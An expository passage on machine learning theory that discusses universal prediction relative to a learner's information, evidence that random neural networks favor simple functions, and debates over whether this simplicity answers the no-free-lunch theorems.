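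### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists. They agree with Goldblum and colleagues that real data has low complexity, but they ask what that complexity is measured relative to and why that measure should continue to work. If the justification is that the measure has worked in the past, the meta-learning theorem applies again.

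A 2026 proposal inspired by Schurz's work is that a learner should prefer what is accessible to it. Each learner has an information vantage point, which is everything it can look up, including its own code. Something is accessible if a short program can produce it from that information. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command. Next year's sports results are inaccessible, because no short command can fetch them yet.

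This explains why the cubic in the nineteen-number example seems like cheating. The straight line f(x) = x is available after one observation. Writing down x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) requires the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which take about as much information to specify as the three labels the formula then "predicts".

Ebtekar and colleagues make the idea precise by letting a fixed universal computer read a string q that contains everything at the vantage point. M^q is Solomonoff's mixture for this computer, so a program's length is measured with q available. If q contains an interpreter for some other language, programs in that language need only a few extra bits to point to the interpreter.

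Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with a rival predictor μ_p, whose code is p. Let L stand for total log loss. For any data x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant,

where

MI^q(p : x) = log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)).

M^(p,q) is the mixture for a computer that can read both p and q, so MI^q(p : x) is how many bits access to the rival's code p would remove from the loss. The constant depends only on the choice of computer. A rival can beat M^q only to the extent that its code contains information about the data beyond what q contains.

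The proof starts with a universal predictor that is given p. It does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because one of the programs in its mixture runs p. Giving it q as well worsens its predictions by at most another constant. So the rival's advantage over M^q cannot be much greater than the gain from giving the predictor p in addition to q, which is MI^q(p : x).

Suppose the cook chooses next year's breakfasts by tossing a coin 365 times and locks the list in a safe. A rival with the list in its code can beat M^q by about 365 bits. If the cook posts the list online, the list becomes part of q, and the rival's advantage shrinks to roughly the length of the command that fetches it.

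The new bound can also be much smaller than the old one. Suppose a rival's code contains a million random 32-bit numbers. The old bound allows a regret of more than 32 million bits, because the program is that long. Under Theorem 3, the random numbers add almost nothing to the bound, because they contain no information about the data.

A second theorem limits how much of the missing information a program can supply. If a 100-bit program writes the rival's code using q and any number of coin tosses, the code will on average contain at most about 100 bits of new information about the data, plus a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, including an engineer's thinking when designing a predictor. It follows that no engineer at this vantage point can expect to design a predictor that does much better than M^q.

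### A different standard of success

Theorem 3 guarantees M^q low regret against accessible rivals, but M^q may still predict badly. If the breakfasts are like coin tosses, M^q loses about 1 bit a day, and its regret is small because every accessible rival does just as badly. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure of accurate predictions, only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better. The proposal does not refute Wolpert's theorem, which is about the errors themselves, because it replaces the goal of low error with low regret.

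They also prove a more familiar kind of bound. If a computable random process produces the data, the expected loss of M^q exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most the complexity of that process, measured from the vantage point. They consider this result weaker, because a learner's information limits which rivals the learner could have used instead, but not how complicated the world is.

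The change of standard is reasonable for someone choosing a method, since it makes little sense to regret not using a predictor that nobody could have written. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, who still has to assume that some accessible program fits the data well.

The choice of computer also still matters. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone could agree on a simple reference computer, chosen to keep the constants in their theorems small. Putting more languages into q makes this choice less important, but with only three observations, even a small constant can outweigh all the data. The problem Leike and Hutter raised about reference languages is therefore milder but not solved.

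It also matters whether past experience goes into q or into the data. Suppose a diner has a record of a million tasty breakfasts. If the record is part of the sequence that M^q has been predicting, M^q gives a bad breakfast tomorrow a probability close to zero. If the record is in q and scoring starts tomorrow, M^q still gives a bad breakfast some minimum probability, however long the record is, because a short program that outputs "not tasty" has no past losses to lower its weight. The information in q makes some predictors easier to write, but it does not count as evidence against the others.

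The theorem also holds only for log loss. Under zero-one loss, which Wolpert's theorem uses, a learner must name one outcome each day and cannot protect itself by answering 1/2. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that some sequence makes M^q wrong every time. On 1,000 such breakfasts it makes 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of the rules "always tasty" and "always bad" makes at most 500. No ordinary cook could produce this sequence, because the cook would need the predictions of M^q, which no program can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a version of the theorem for other losses could take this into account, but they have not proved one.

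The most serious difficulty is that nobody can implement M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues set aside clairvoyant rivals as inaccessible for the same reason. They defend M^q as an idealization that ignores computing time, suggesting that with unlimited time even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They leave a time-limited version to future work.

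Putnam's cook is still a problem for any learner that someone can actually run. The learner's own code is part of its vantage point, so a short program can read that code and work out what the cook will serve. This program is accessible by the definition above and needs little more computing time than the learner. On the cook's breakfasts, the learner's regret against this program grows by at least 1 bit every day.

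## Do neural networks prefer simple functions before they see data?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but people do train neural networks, usually without an explicit preference for short programs. Several groups of researchers have argued that networks favor simple functions anyway because of how their weights determine their predictions. To check this, they study networks before training, when the weights are still random.

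### From weights to functions

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed formula, called an activation function, to the total. One common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights and constants in small steps that reduce the error on the training data. From here on, "weights" includes the constants.

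The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings can give the same function, so if we draw the weights at random, some functions may appear far more often than others. These frequencies are a prior over functions.

A network with one neuron is small enough to check by hand. Suppose bowls of oatmeal differ only in whether they are hot and whether they are bright, so there are four kinds of bowl and 16 possible menus. The network predicts "tasty" if

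w₁ × hot + w₂ × bright + b > 0,

where "hot" and "bright" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

| Menu | Settings that compute it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | 12 | 44% |
| Every bowl is tasty | 4 | 15% |
| Each of 11 others, such as "tasty if hot" | 1 | 4% |
| Each of the last three, such as "tasty if hot or bright but not both" | 0 | 0% |

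A uniform prior over menus would give each of them 6.25%. (The first menu beats the second only because a total of exactly zero counts as "not tasty".)

Suppose the diner has tasted every kind except the hot, bright one, and none was tasty. Thirteen settings fit these labels, and twelve of them predict that the last bowl isn't tasty either. A setting chosen at random from these thirteen predicts "not tasty" with 92% probability, while a function chosen at random from those that fit would do so with 50% probability, by the counting fact. If the true rule is "tasty only if hot and bright", the network is wrong 92% of the time, so the no-free-lunch theorem still holds.

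### A network with 2¹²⁸ possible functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) made the same kind of count for a larger network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network has seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one yes-or-no output, for a total of about 2,000 weights. The seven inputs can be set in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them.

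They drew up to ten billion random settings. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the hundredth most common about 0.011%, and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can reveal only about the first ten orders of magnitude, and the rest is extrapolation. The formula fits the observed part well without any adjustable constants.

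Every function with a high probability was also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing each function as a string of 128 labels and calculating its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression method published in 1976. The method cuts a string into pieces, starting a new piece whenever the current one no longer matches anything earlier in the string. It cuts 0101010101 into three pieces (0, 1 and 01010101) and 1001011100 into five (1, 0, 01, 011 and 100). The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forward and backward, times the logarithm of the string's length. The shape of the distribution from which they drew the weights made very little difference to this result.

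Any one simple function is much more probable than any one complicated function, but there are so many more complicated ones that many random networks compute functions that are not very simple. If the formula for P(r) holds throughout, only about half of the draws produce one of the 2⁶⁴ most common functions. Since there are so few short programs, at least half of the draws must then produce functions that take about 63 bits or more to describe, compared with about 128 for a typical function.

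Counting how often each function appears is impossible for larger networks because no function would appear twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead labeled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 with a four-layer image network, using 250 random settings of the network. They estimated the probability of each resulting list of labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide random networks closely resemble. The more probable lists were again simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

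### Why a complicated function cannot be common

Valle Pérez and colleagues also borrow an upper bound from algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program lengths. For any function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound holds because a common function always has a short description. A short program can build the network, try every setting of the weights on a fine grid, and list the resulting functions with their frequencies. Given this list, a code can identify a function of probability P in about log₂(1/P) bits. A function with a probability of one in 1,000 therefore needs about 10 bits beyond the length of the program.

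Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can be converted into code lengths, but the bound is more informative than that conversion because the program that generates this prior is short. If someone built a network specially to favor one complicated menu, the network's description would have to be long, and the bound would allow that menu to be common.

The argument does not prove that networks are biased, because the bound would still hold if every function were produced by the same number of weight settings. The bound rules out functions that are both complicated and common, but it allows simple functions to be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

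### Which language models were untrained?

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, but only GPT-2 in untrained form.

Researchers tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by small formulas, which combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, and larger versions of the model assigned more probability to simple sequences than smaller ones did. Since GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, this result doesn't show what the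 network favored before training.

Goldblum and colleagues used untrained GPT-2 networks to generate a million sequences of ten binary tokens, with new random weights for each sequence. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Sequences with low complexity were far more common than the others. The untrained networks also predicted the next token better than chance when the true sequence was repetitive, but their accuracy averaged over all 1,024 possible sequences was 50%, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

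A test with sequences of 100 tokens shows how strong the preference is. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences from each source:

| Source | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 98.00, 97.99, 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2 (the same three sizes) | 60.81, 48.41, 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from coin tosses by about 0.36, or less than half a percent. With so many sequences, even a difference this small is statistically significant. It would appear if about four in every thousand untrained networks repeated a single token and the rest behaved like coin tosses. Training lowered the average by at least 37, so nearly all of the preference for repetition on this test came from data.

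### Finding a fit without gradient descent

A bias toward simple functions in random networks matters for learning only if it persists through training. Gradient descent might have a much stronger bias of its own, or it might tend to find the rare parameter settings that compute complicated functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the parameter settings that fit the data. To test this, they trained the seven-input network many times on 118 of its 128 possible inputs. Ten inputs remained unseen, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit the training data. They compared how often training found each function with an estimate of how often random sampling would have found it. The two frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter.

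They call this promising but say the question needs much more work. Plain gradient descent did not reach zero error on this task, so they used two variants of it. The agreement was also significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread of random weights. In their image experiments, the trained weights did have a much smaller spread than they had assumed. They take this as a possible sign that gradient descent adds a helpful bias of its own.

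A more direct test is to remove gradient descent altogether. Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, using a method called guess and check. The method draws random weights repeatedly until a network classifies every training example correctly, as Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. In small experiments, these networks did as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

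The experiments had to be small because guessing is slow. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of matching each label, ten labels would take about 1,000 guesses and fifty would take about 10¹⁵. In practice, gradient descent is necessary to find a fit, but the result suggests that a fit found without it may still generalize, at least at this scale.

### Why random fits resemble narrow networks

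Buzaglo and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why guess and check can work. Suppose a random network has probability p of computing the true function exactly, and we want an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Then it is enough to have more than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the test cases.

The proof treats the guesses as a small model class. On average, it takes at most 1/p guesses to find a network that fits, because the true function always fits. The guesses don't depend on the training data, so someone could have listed them beforehand. The learner in effect chooses from about 1/p functions, and the guarantee for finite classes depends on that number only through its logarithm.

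We still need to show that p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the "teacher", computes the true function, and that the learner uses a wider network, the "student". Suppose inputs have 20 features, the teacher has one layer of five neurons, and the student has one layer of 1,000. Every weight takes one of 256 values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if five of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 995 have no effect on the output. This fixes the 105 weights that feed into the five neurons, the 1,000 weights that lead from the neurons to the output, and the output's constant. The other 20,895 weights can have any values.

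So only 1,106 of the student's 22,001 weights matter, and p is at least 256⁻¹¹⁰⁶. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 61,000 examples. A classical guarantee that covered every possible student would require about 1.2 million.

This works because a function that needs few neurons leaves most of the weights free, so a huge number of weight settings compute it. But the theorem assumes that a narrow teacher network can compute the target. If the labels are coin tosses, no narrow network computes them, and the guarantee becomes useless.

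Counting exact copies also requires weights with a limited number of possible values. If weights can vary continuously, a random weight is exactly zero with probability zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only for networks with a single hidden layer. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the result to ReLU networks of any depth. They replace exact copies with near-copies, in which every weight may move slightly without changing the function much. Suppose the narrow network has width w and depth d, the wide one has width W and depth D, and there are n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error of a random fit is then at most about

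w × d × W × D / n.

This grows in proportion to W, while the number of weights grows as W², so the penalty for making the network too wide is fairly mild.

Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. A network that fits those labels must disagree with the true function on them, but they prove it can still be right almost everywhere else. Their proof adds a small circuit to the narrow network that produces a spike at each wrongly labeled input without changing the output for other inputs. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error rate is roughly that share times the width, W. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, the limit is 10, which gives no information because an error rate can't exceed 1.

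### Activation functions and the size of the weights

So far the evidence comes mostly from ReLU networks and close relatives. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether other designs have the same preference. They drew random weights, ran each network on a regular grid of inputs, and treated the outputs as an image. Like a sound, an image is a sum of waves, and the study's main measure of complexity is the average frequency of those waves, weighted by their strength. An image with fine detail has a higher average frequency than a smooth one.

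Almost all the random ReLU networks produced smooth images, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. This is compatible with the estimate for the seven-input network, because a smooth image can still take many bits to describe exactly. But networks whose activation function was a sine wave, a bell curve or tanh (an S-shaped curve) produced much more complex images as their weights or number of layers increased.

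The size of the weights matters for some activation functions and not for others. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 20 multiplies its output by 20 but leaves its shape the same, with a single bend at zero. A sine function does change shape. As x goes from −1 to 1, sin(x) completes less than a third of a wave, while sin(20x) completes more than six.

Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, made the size of the weights almost irrelevant. Residual connections, which let signals skip past a layer, kept complexity low for every activation function. Multiplying signals by one another, as language models do, raised complexity. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

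Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up waves of all frequencies at random strengths, so the images it produces with random weights look like television static. They describe this network as practically useless, although gradient descent can train it, and report that guess and check stops working with it. Fitting the data is therefore not enough for good predictions, and the results of Chiang and colleagues depend on the kind of network they used.

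The same pattern appeared in untrained GPT-2. Teney and colleagues started from a random token, always added the most probable next token, and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting 100 tokens. The standard design produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while sine and tanh made them more complex. Always choosing the most probable token likely causes more repetition than random sampling would, so these results don't show that the small effect in Goldblum and colleagues' test was actually large.

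Standard neural networks favor simple functions, but these findings show that some other designs do not. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs and similar components became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data. If so, the preference a new network has before it sees any data reflects its designers' extensive experience with earlier data. Most of these experiments used small networks with two inputs, so it is less certain how well the details apply to large models.

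### What counts as simple?

Each of these studies uses a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The stand-ins often agree, but they measure different things:

| Stand-in | What it measures | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the labels divide between 0 and 1 | It rates 10101010… as highly as coin tosses |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | How many new pieces a string contains | The digits of π look random |
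| Size of a logical formula | How many "and", "or" and "not" operations compute the labels | Some short programs need huge formulas |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one or two inputs changes the label | A regular pattern can change at every step |
| Repeating block | The length of the block that repeats | It detects only exact repetition |
| Arithmetic formula | The length of a code for a formula that gives the sequence | It depends on which operations the formulas allow |
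| Frequency or polynomial order | How quickly the output rises and falls | Fine, regular stripes count as complex |
| Narrowest teacher | How few neurons of the same type compute the function | It depends on the activation function |

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the first four measures and found that the common functions were simple by all of them. They speculate that networks may approximate the universal prior, but say that connecting the two rigorously needs more theory.

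The parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, poses a difficulty for this idea. A very short program computes it, so the universal prior gives it a high weight. But changing any single input changes the label, and writing the function as a list of alternatives takes 64 cases for seven inputs. Parity for two inputs is the menu "tasty if hot or bright but not both", which the one-neuron network above could not compute. Teney and colleagues note that standard networks are known to have difficulty learning parity. These networks seem to favor smooth functions more than functions with short programs.

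The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues leaves the meaning of "simple" even more open. It holds for any activation function that maps zero to zero, including sine. A single sine neuron with a large weight computes a rapidly oscillating function, which is simple by the theorem's standard because it needs only one neuron. The theorem therefore shows that random networks are biased toward functions that are easy to express in their own architecture, but it doesn't establish whether those functions are smooth or suit real data.

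Another stand-in is circuit size, the number of elementary operations needed to compute a function. Parity is simple by this measure, since six comparisons of two values are enough for seven inputs. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) connects circuit size to ResNets, which are networks with residual connections. He considers functions for which a more accurate approximation needs a much larger circuit, such as more than 100 times the size for a tenth of the error. For these functions, he shows that minimizing a certain weighted sum of the absolute values of a ResNet's weights amounts to finding a circuit that fits the data and is within "a power of 2" of the smallest size.

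Jacot calls this a computational Occam's razor. The result applies to a learner that keeps its weights small while fitting data, but random weights are not the result of any minimization. It could help explain why trained networks compute simple functions, but it is not evidence that untrained networks favor them.

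## Does the match between simple data and simple networks answer the theorems?

Real datasets are much simpler than almost all possible ones, and standard neural networks favor simple functions even with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues use these findings to reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. They argue that networks do well because their inductive bias suits the problems people actually have, so an average over all possible problems is irrelevant to anyone building a model. They accept that inductive biases deserve debate, but write that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in it.

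### One flexible learner for many problems

Many researchers had concluded from the theorems that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner, and that a person has to choose it. For a long time, engineers worked this way. They wrote programs by hand to detect features such as edges in photographs, and later used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text and other sequences. Transformers have since replaced many of these specialized designs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this as a move to "transformers for everything" and considers it the opposite of what people expected from the theorems.

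Wilson recommends a flexible model class with a soft inductive bias instead of a restriction bias. For example, a strict design for a network that predicts molecular properties guarantees the same answer however the molecule is rotated, while a softer design allows answers that depend on the rotation but discourages them. Wilson reports that the soft version often does as well as the strict one when the symmetry is exact, and much better when it is approximate.

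His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x. Suppose a learner picks the curve a + bx + cx² that fits its data exactly and has the smallest value of a² + 100b² + 10,000c². If it has seen the value 1 at x = 1 and the value 2 at x = 2, it picks a nearly straight curve and predicts about 3.06 at x = 3. If the value there is 5, the learner switches to x² − 2x + 2, which fits all three observations.

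Wilson tested this idea on three problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes. In every case, a degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as a quadratic or an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial. Goldblum and colleagues ran a similar test with two image networks. GoogLeNet, a small network, does well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. A large vision transformer does the reverse. The researchers mixed the two networks' outputs in adjustable proportions and penalized the transformer's share. The mixture did well on both the small and the large datasets.

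A learner can allow for many more functions with only a small increase in the margin, because in learning theory's weighted bound the margin depends on the weight of the chosen function and not on how many others were available. Suppose the chosen function has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the learner has 10,000 examples. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 6.0 percentage points. Dividing every weight by 1,000 to make room for many more functions raises it only to 6.3 points.

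This is a strong reply to the advice that every problem needs its own learner. A flexible learner with a soft preference can do well on both simple and moderately complicated targets. It fails on targets with no pattern, but its user has no way to pick a learner that succeeds on those.

### Changing the strength of the preference

If the match explains why networks predict well, weakening a network's preference for simplicity should make its predictions worse, especially on simple targets. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Earlier studies could rarely change the preference by much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success.

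The targets were yes-or-no functions of seven inputs, as in the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues used a ten-layer network with the tanh activation function, which let them control the network's bias toward simple functions by changing the spread of the random starting weights. The bias is about as strong as a ReLU network's when the weights have a standard deviation of 1, and weaker when the standard deviation is 8.

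For each target, they trained the network from 1,000 different starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. They stopped training when the network got all 64 right, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training labels. For comparison, they considered a learner that picks one of these functions at random.

| Learner | Error on simple targets | Error on very complex targets |
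|---|---|---|
| Network with the strong preference | Lowest | High |
| Network with the weaker preference | Significantly higher | High |
| Random choice among functions that fit | About 50% | About 50% |

The network with the strong preference usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the other usually learned more complex ones. The difference between their errors shrank as the target became more complex.

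Mingard and colleagues estimate that, before training, even the network with the weaker preference for simple functions computed the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This preference was not enough because there are so many complex functions.

Each extra bit of description roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern with a standard deviation of 1. If each extra bit instead lowered the probability of a single function by only 40%, a function would be about 10²² times as probable as one that takes 100 more bits to describe. But there would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with the longer description length, so as a group they would be about 80 million times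 as probable.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. "Exactly" seems too strong, since in the 2023 version they describe the measured distribution over complexity as nearly flat.

A similar calculation shows why complex targets remain difficult. A function unrelated to the target fits 64 labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If a random network computes the target with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, it is far more likely to compute the target than to fit the labels by luck, but if that probability is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a lucky fit is more likely.

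Mingard and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity by the probability that the best such functions fit the training set. The products matched the main trends in how often gradient descent found functions of each complexity. This suggests that the bias present before training, rather than a special property of gradient descent, explains most of the result.

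They also tried a hard limit on complexity, this time with 100 training inputs. When the limit was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually could not fit the data. Their errors were lowest when the limit equaled the target's complexity. Raising it further steadily increased the error of the random learner but hardly affected the network with the strong preference. This is good evidence for Wilson's claim that a soft preference can replace a restriction, at least for simple targets.

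Tests on images gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A larger spread of starting weights or more layers led to worse predictions. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the digits' training labels, which made the target more complex, the strong preference for simple functions gave less of an advantage.

Mingard and colleagues could not make the preference much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, so they did not find out whether ordinary networks have the best amount of it. A larger spread of weights also makes a tanh network more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, so their experiment does not separate a preference for short descriptions from a preference for smooth functions.

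### Tables turned into pictures

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the bias of an image network could be useful for data unrelated to images. They took tables from areas such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels.

Convolutional networks look for the same local patterns all over an image. This makes sense for photographs, where neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object, but the order of columns in a table is often arbitrary. When a table of flights is turned into an image, airline and departure time may be neighboring pixels only because someone put those columns side by side.

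The networks still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues then used the bound with weights to calculate an upper limit on each network's error from its training error and compressed size. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the margin added to the training error at 95% confidence falls from about 59 percentage points when the table has 10,000 rows to 19 points with 100,000 and 6 points with a million.

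The bounds were close to the error rates Goldblum and colleagues measured on test data. For example, if a network has a test error of 20% and the bound guarantees at most 24%, its training error and small compressed size account for most of its success. They conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success on tabular data.

The bound supports the weaker conclusion that the networks could express short functions that fit these tables and probably predict new rows well. But the compression method restricts training to a few thousand adjustable numbers, so some of the simplicity comes from the method rather than from the network's own bias toward simple functions. The experiment also compares each network's bound with that same network's test error, so it doesn't show whether a learner designed for tables would have predicted better.

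### Where a weaker preference does better

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the usual preference for simple functions is too strong. Activation functions strongly affect how complex a random network's outputs are, so they developed a way to learn a new one for each task. On image classification, the best ones they found were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother version, GeLU. On several other tasks, the learned activation functions favored more complex functions and predicted better than ReLU.

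These results are compatible with the experiment on tables. A network can predict flight delays much better than guessing and still do worse than one with a different bias. But the results suggest that no single strength of preference for simplicity is best for all real problems. Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference of ReLU networks is close to optimal for image classification but not universally useful. They add that researchers need better ways to describe inductive biases than "complexity" alone.

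*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* raises a different objection, that a very simple solution to a long-standing problem probably relies on superficial features of the training data, even if it also does well on held-out examples. Vision is one such problem, since evolution took millions of years to produce it and engineers worked on it for decades.

### Does one kind of network suit everything?

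The use of transformers for many kinds of data is good evidence for the reply. Wilson cites a study in which language models trained only on text forecast numerical time series competitively with models built for that purpose. He also reports that trained vision transformers can be more consistent than convolutional networks when an image shifts slightly. Convolutional networks are meant to have this consistency built in, but in practice distortions inside them reduce it.

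Whether the match holds is less settled for tables than for images and text. Goldblum and colleagues say that people increasingly use transformers for tables, among other kinds of data. But Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues as evidence that the inductive bias of ReLU networks is inadequate for tables. Both could be right, because people can use transformers with a different activation function or different training.

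For the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of networks contains many learners. Two transformers with the same design but different pretraining can make different predictions from the same new examples, so they count as two learners. Wilson compares a pretrained transformer to a large mixture of models, from which a suitable combination is chosen using the new data. On this view, much of the transformer's inductive bias comes from its pretraining data. The success of the transformer design shows that it can acquire many useful biases, but not that one bias suits every problem.

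Transformers also cannot use every simple pattern. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many short programs that need more. They cite transformers' failures on simple recursive problems, in which the same step applies repeatedly to its own results. A transformer can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but it can still take only a finite amount of text into account.

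### Is there a theorem behind "simplicity"?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the reply uses the word "simplicity" in a new sense. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a model class, and a theorem connects it to a small gap between training error and true error. In the newer explanations, a single function is simple because it is smooth, has small weights or has a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this second kind of simplicity. They conclude that using the familiar word hides a substantial assumption about which functions predict well.

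Wilson's best answer is that the bound with weights does apply to single functions. Someone can train a network in any way, compress the resulting file and put the compressed size into the formula. The bound's weights do not have to match the true distribution of targets or be used in training. Wilson cites one such calculation, which showed with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

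The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed to a small file, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for it. The VC dimension of the network's model class is the same in both cases. Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization.

This answers part of the objection, since a function with low training error and a short code probably has a low true error. But the bound holds equally for any code fixed in advance, so it gives no reason to favor functions that are simple in any ordinary sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. They also note that Wilson's theorem is essentially the classical result behind structural risk minimization.

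The bound explains much less when a network fits noisy labels perfectly. Suppose someone replaces 10% of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 with random wrong ones, and a network fits them all. Its description must then contain enough information to identify the wrong labels and their values, about 39,000 bits. The margin is therefore at least 52 percentage points, even if the network's actual error is much lower. Wilson reports that a Gaussian process fitted altered CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicted reasonably well, with performance falling steadily as he altered more of them. A bound of 52% is better than the 90% error of random guessing, but it leaves most of this performance unexplained.

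Classical theory has a similar gap, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. It does not guarantee that the model class contains a good function. Wilson's bound gives a valid guarantee about the error of a network that has already been trained and compressed. Before training, however, expecting that some short function will fit the data requires an assumption.

### Measuring both sides with the same tool

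Part of the apparent match comes from how researchers measured it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to show that real labels are simple, so "simple" means that a compressible network predicts the labels well. Saying that the network succeeds because the labels are simple then comes close to repeating that it succeeds.

The explanation is more informative if simplicity is measured without a network. The bzip2 tests did this for text and audio, but they measured the inputs, not the labels. Mingard and colleagues calculated the complexity of each seven-input target before training, using a compression method without a network. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that simplicity helps explain success, although its targets had only 128 possible input combinations.

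The data must also have the kind of simplicity that the network favors. A dataset full of parity patterns, for example, would be simple by Kolmogorov's measure but still a poor match for standard networks.

### The appeal to past success

Even if independent measurements had confirmed the match on every kind of data so far, Ebtekar and colleagues would say that using this record to predict success on the next kind also relies on past experience, so the meta-learning theorem still applies.

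They also doubt that a soft preference can guarantee good predictions by itself. A small model class protects a learner against overfitting, but it may contain no function that fits the data. The class of all functions always contains one that fits, but a soft preference among them prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that we can prove protection against either of these failures, but not both.

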